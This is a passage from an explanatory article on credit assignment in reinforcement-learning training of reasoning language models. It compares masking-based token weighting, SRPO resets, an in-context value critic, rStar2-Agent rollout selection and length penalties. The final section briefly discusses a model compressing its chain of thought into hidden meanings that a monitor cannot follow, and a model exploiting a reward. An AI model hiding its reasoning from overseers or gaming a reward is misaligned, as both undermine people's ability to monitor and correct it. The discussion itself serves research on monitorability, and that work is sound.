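| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
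| Llama 3.2-3B | 78.2% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gains were about one point, and only the gain for Qwen2.5-3B was statistically significant. But the weighted runs reached the final accuracy of the uniform-credit runs after 100 to 225 updates, which could make up for the slower steps. Inverting the weights gave the worst result for every model, so the scores seem to contain some information about which tokens matter.

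The scores also look sensible. Chains of calculation were 11 times as common among the most important spans as among the least important. About 3.5% of the 13,737 spans were *distractors*, which made the answer more likely when the researchers masked them. This analysis comes closer to a search for idle text than any test of TACO or STAPO, but the training methods are still compared on accuracy.

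Even so, the method credits text that didn't help. The lowest possible weight is 0.5, so a distractor in a correct rollout still gets half the usual credit, and a stumble outside the detected spans gets full credit.

Masking also has the weaknesses of other removal tests, because it holds the rest of the rollout fixed and gives the model unfamiliar text. Khandoga and colleagues report that the log-probability of the answer typically drops by 50 to 500, which is very large for an answer that is just a short number. Either the scale is unusual or the model handles the padding very badly.

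### Starting again from a mistake

Another way to narrow the credit is to return to an earlier point in a rollout and try again. SRPO, the method in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), does this with failed rollouts. The model writes its reasoning as a series of marked steps. When a rollout fails, the same model reviews it to find the first wrong step. Training then samples four new continuations from just before that step and compares their rewards with one another. The shared text before the reset gets no update.

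This keeps anything in the shared text from getting accidental credit or blame. It also provides a better baseline, because all four continuations start from the same reasoning. As the random-walk example showed, a baseline that reflects the reasoning so far reduces an idle token's chance movements.

All the tokens in a new continuation still share one advantage. If only one of the four succeeds, each of its tokens gets +1.73, including any mistakes. The other half of each prompt's rollouts come from ordinary GRPO, which credits every token from start to finish. Resets therefore reduce the number of incidental tokens that get credit, but they don't identify which tokens are incidental.

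Samanta and colleagues gave every method eight rollouts per prompt. SRPO had the best score on seven of ten benchmarks with one model and six with another. In a programming test, it reached the same pass rates as GRPO two to three times faster, although training on the same number of prompts took about 1.5 times as long. A version that reset to random steps did about as well as GRPO, so the choice of reset point seems to matter.

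About half of the reset points the model chose came after its first mistake, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5, so the shared text still contained the error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the shared text had no error and in 16.3% when it did.

The benchmark gains are also hard to attribute to better credit assignment. Qwen2.5-14B was trained on olympiad mathematics, but its accuracy there was 26.0% before any training and 25.5% after SRPO. Its largest improvement was in physics, from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of almost 12 points between runs. The model may have learned something more general, such as giving its answers in the expected format.

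Samanta and colleagues measured accuracy and where the updates fell, but they didn't measure idle text. Their resets start from failed rollouts, so they don't test which parts of a successful one were unnecessary. Resetting a successful rollout just before a stumble would be closer to the resampling test for idleness, but doing this for every suspicious word during training would take much more compute.

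### A critic that reads other attempts

With an accurate critic and PPO's λ at 0, an idle token gets no credit, as the first section showed, but the critics researchers have tested were far too inaccurate for this. Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, try to improve the critic by giving it more information. Their critic is a language model that reads up to 32 other rollouts for the same problem, and their rewards, before it estimates the chance of success at each token of a rollout. The other rollouts show which answers are correct and where the model being trained tends to go wrong.

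The critic must not have access to the outcome of the current rollout. If it did, it could predict the reward at every token, and every advantage would be zero. Manvi and colleagues confirmed this by training a critic with that information. Its training error fell to zero, but its estimates were useless for telling tokens apart.

To check the estimates, they chose nine points in each of 16 rollouts and sampled eight continuations from each point. Reading other rollouts reduced the critic's squared error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a rollout, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle, and from 0.05 to 0.02 in the last third.

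They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 rollouts, using values that the critic had computed in advance:

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, standard critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, standard critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, critic with other rollouts, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
| PPO, critic with other rollouts, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

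The new critic made little difference when credit depended mostly on the final reward, but it turned the worst result among the trained models into the best when credit depended entirely on the critic. This is strong evidence that its token-level estimates were informative. The comparison somewhat favours the new critic because it had also learned from a large set of earlier rollouts. But fine-tuning the model on the successful rollouts from that set reached only 13.0% on AIME 2025, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the result.

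Finding idle tokens requires much finer accuracy. A squared error of 0.12 corresponds to a typical error of about 35 percentage points, though some of that is noise from using only eight continuations. At λ = 0, a token's credit is the estimate just after it minus the estimate just before it, so an error that affects both equally cancels, but an error caused by the token itself remains. If the critic wrongly raised its estimate after every "wait", each one would get undeserved credit, and this bias would not average out as GRPO's noise does.

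Manvi and colleagues show examples in which the estimate changes at meaningful events, such as an arithmetic slip or a correction. They didn't test whether the estimate stays flat when the model writes filler. The experiment also used a single small model and a fixed critic. In a longer run, developers would have to update the critic as the model changed. The critic also needs a long context to read all the other rollouts.

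### Learning from cleaner successes

Developers can also choose which successful rollouts to learn from without changing how credit is assigned within each one. Rollout editing creates shorter successes, whereas Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *rStar2-Agent*, select from successes the model has already produced. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model at Microsoft to solve mathematics problems using Python code. With ordinary GRPO, the share of tool calls in correct rollouts that contained errors fell at first, then levelled off at about 10% for one model and 15% for another.

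Their method samples 32 rollouts per problem and keeps 16, half of the failures and half of the successes. It picks the failures at random but favours successes with fewer tool errors and cleaner formatting. An error that didn't change the answer would normally get an average update of zero. Here, successes that contain the error are less likely to enter the update, so the error becomes less common.

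Shang and colleagues measured the unwanted behavior directly and found that the share of tool errors in correct rollouts kept falling under their method. Responses also became shorter and accuracy improved. They selected rollouts rather than explicitly penalizing errors because they thought a penalty could discourage exploration early in training or lead the model to exploit the reward. The main drawback is that the method requires generating twice as many rollouts.

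Selection like this works only when a program can recognise the defect. A failed tool call returns an error message, but nothing similar marks an unnecessary word. Shang and colleagues found that a simple filter for repeated phrases also removed useful reasoning. This makes stumbles hard to filter out, because checking a calculation often means writing much of it again.

### Should developers penalise length?

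A length penalty lowers the reward for each added token, so training doesn't have to identify idle text. Only tokens that raise the chance of success can offset the penalty. This supports the view, which Biddulph shared, that a penalty would mostly eliminate vestigial reasoning.

The effect depends heavily on how long the idle text is. Suppose the penalty takes 0.1 off the reward for every 10,000 tokens, and the model succeeds 70% of the time. By the earlier random-walk formula, we can ask how often the model would have to face a 1% choice to write idle text before the penalty had as much influence as chance:

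| Idle text | Cost in reward | Visits before the penalty matches random drift |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.00001 | about 200 billion |
| A run of 30 words | 0.0003 | about 240 million |
| A passage of 3,000 words | 0.03 | about 24,000 |

The table counts each word as one token. A penalty of this size could remove long, abandoned attempts at a problem, which are the kind of text Biddulph had in mind, but it would do almost nothing about a single repeated word. A penalty large enough to remove one word would also punish any reasoning that didn't help enough to justify its length.

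In experiments by Wei and colleagues, training with GRPO and a length penalty shortened the models' thinking by only 2% to 6%, much less than rollout editing did. Their penalty could have been stronger, but the result shows that adding one doesn't guarantee that unnecessary checking will disappear.

Biddulph still advised against a length penalty, because it also rewards compression. Deleting 100 idle tokens saves as much as squeezing 200 useful tokens into 100. Deleting idle tokens makes the chain of thought easier to read, but compressing useful ones could make it impossible to follow. Someone who monitors the model's reasoning might reasonably prefer some harmless padding to a short text with hidden meanings.

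There is little direct evidence that this happens. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with a length penalty, but the shorthand 1a3orn checked in its reasoning was still readable and saved no tokens.

To test the objection, researchers could train matched models with and without a penalty, then give their chains of thought to a separate model, as Yu and colleagues did to measure sufficiency. If the penalty only removes unneeded text, the separate model should reach the same answers from the shorter chains. If the penalty hides reasoning in fewer words, the separate model should do worse while the model trained with the penalty stays just as accurate.
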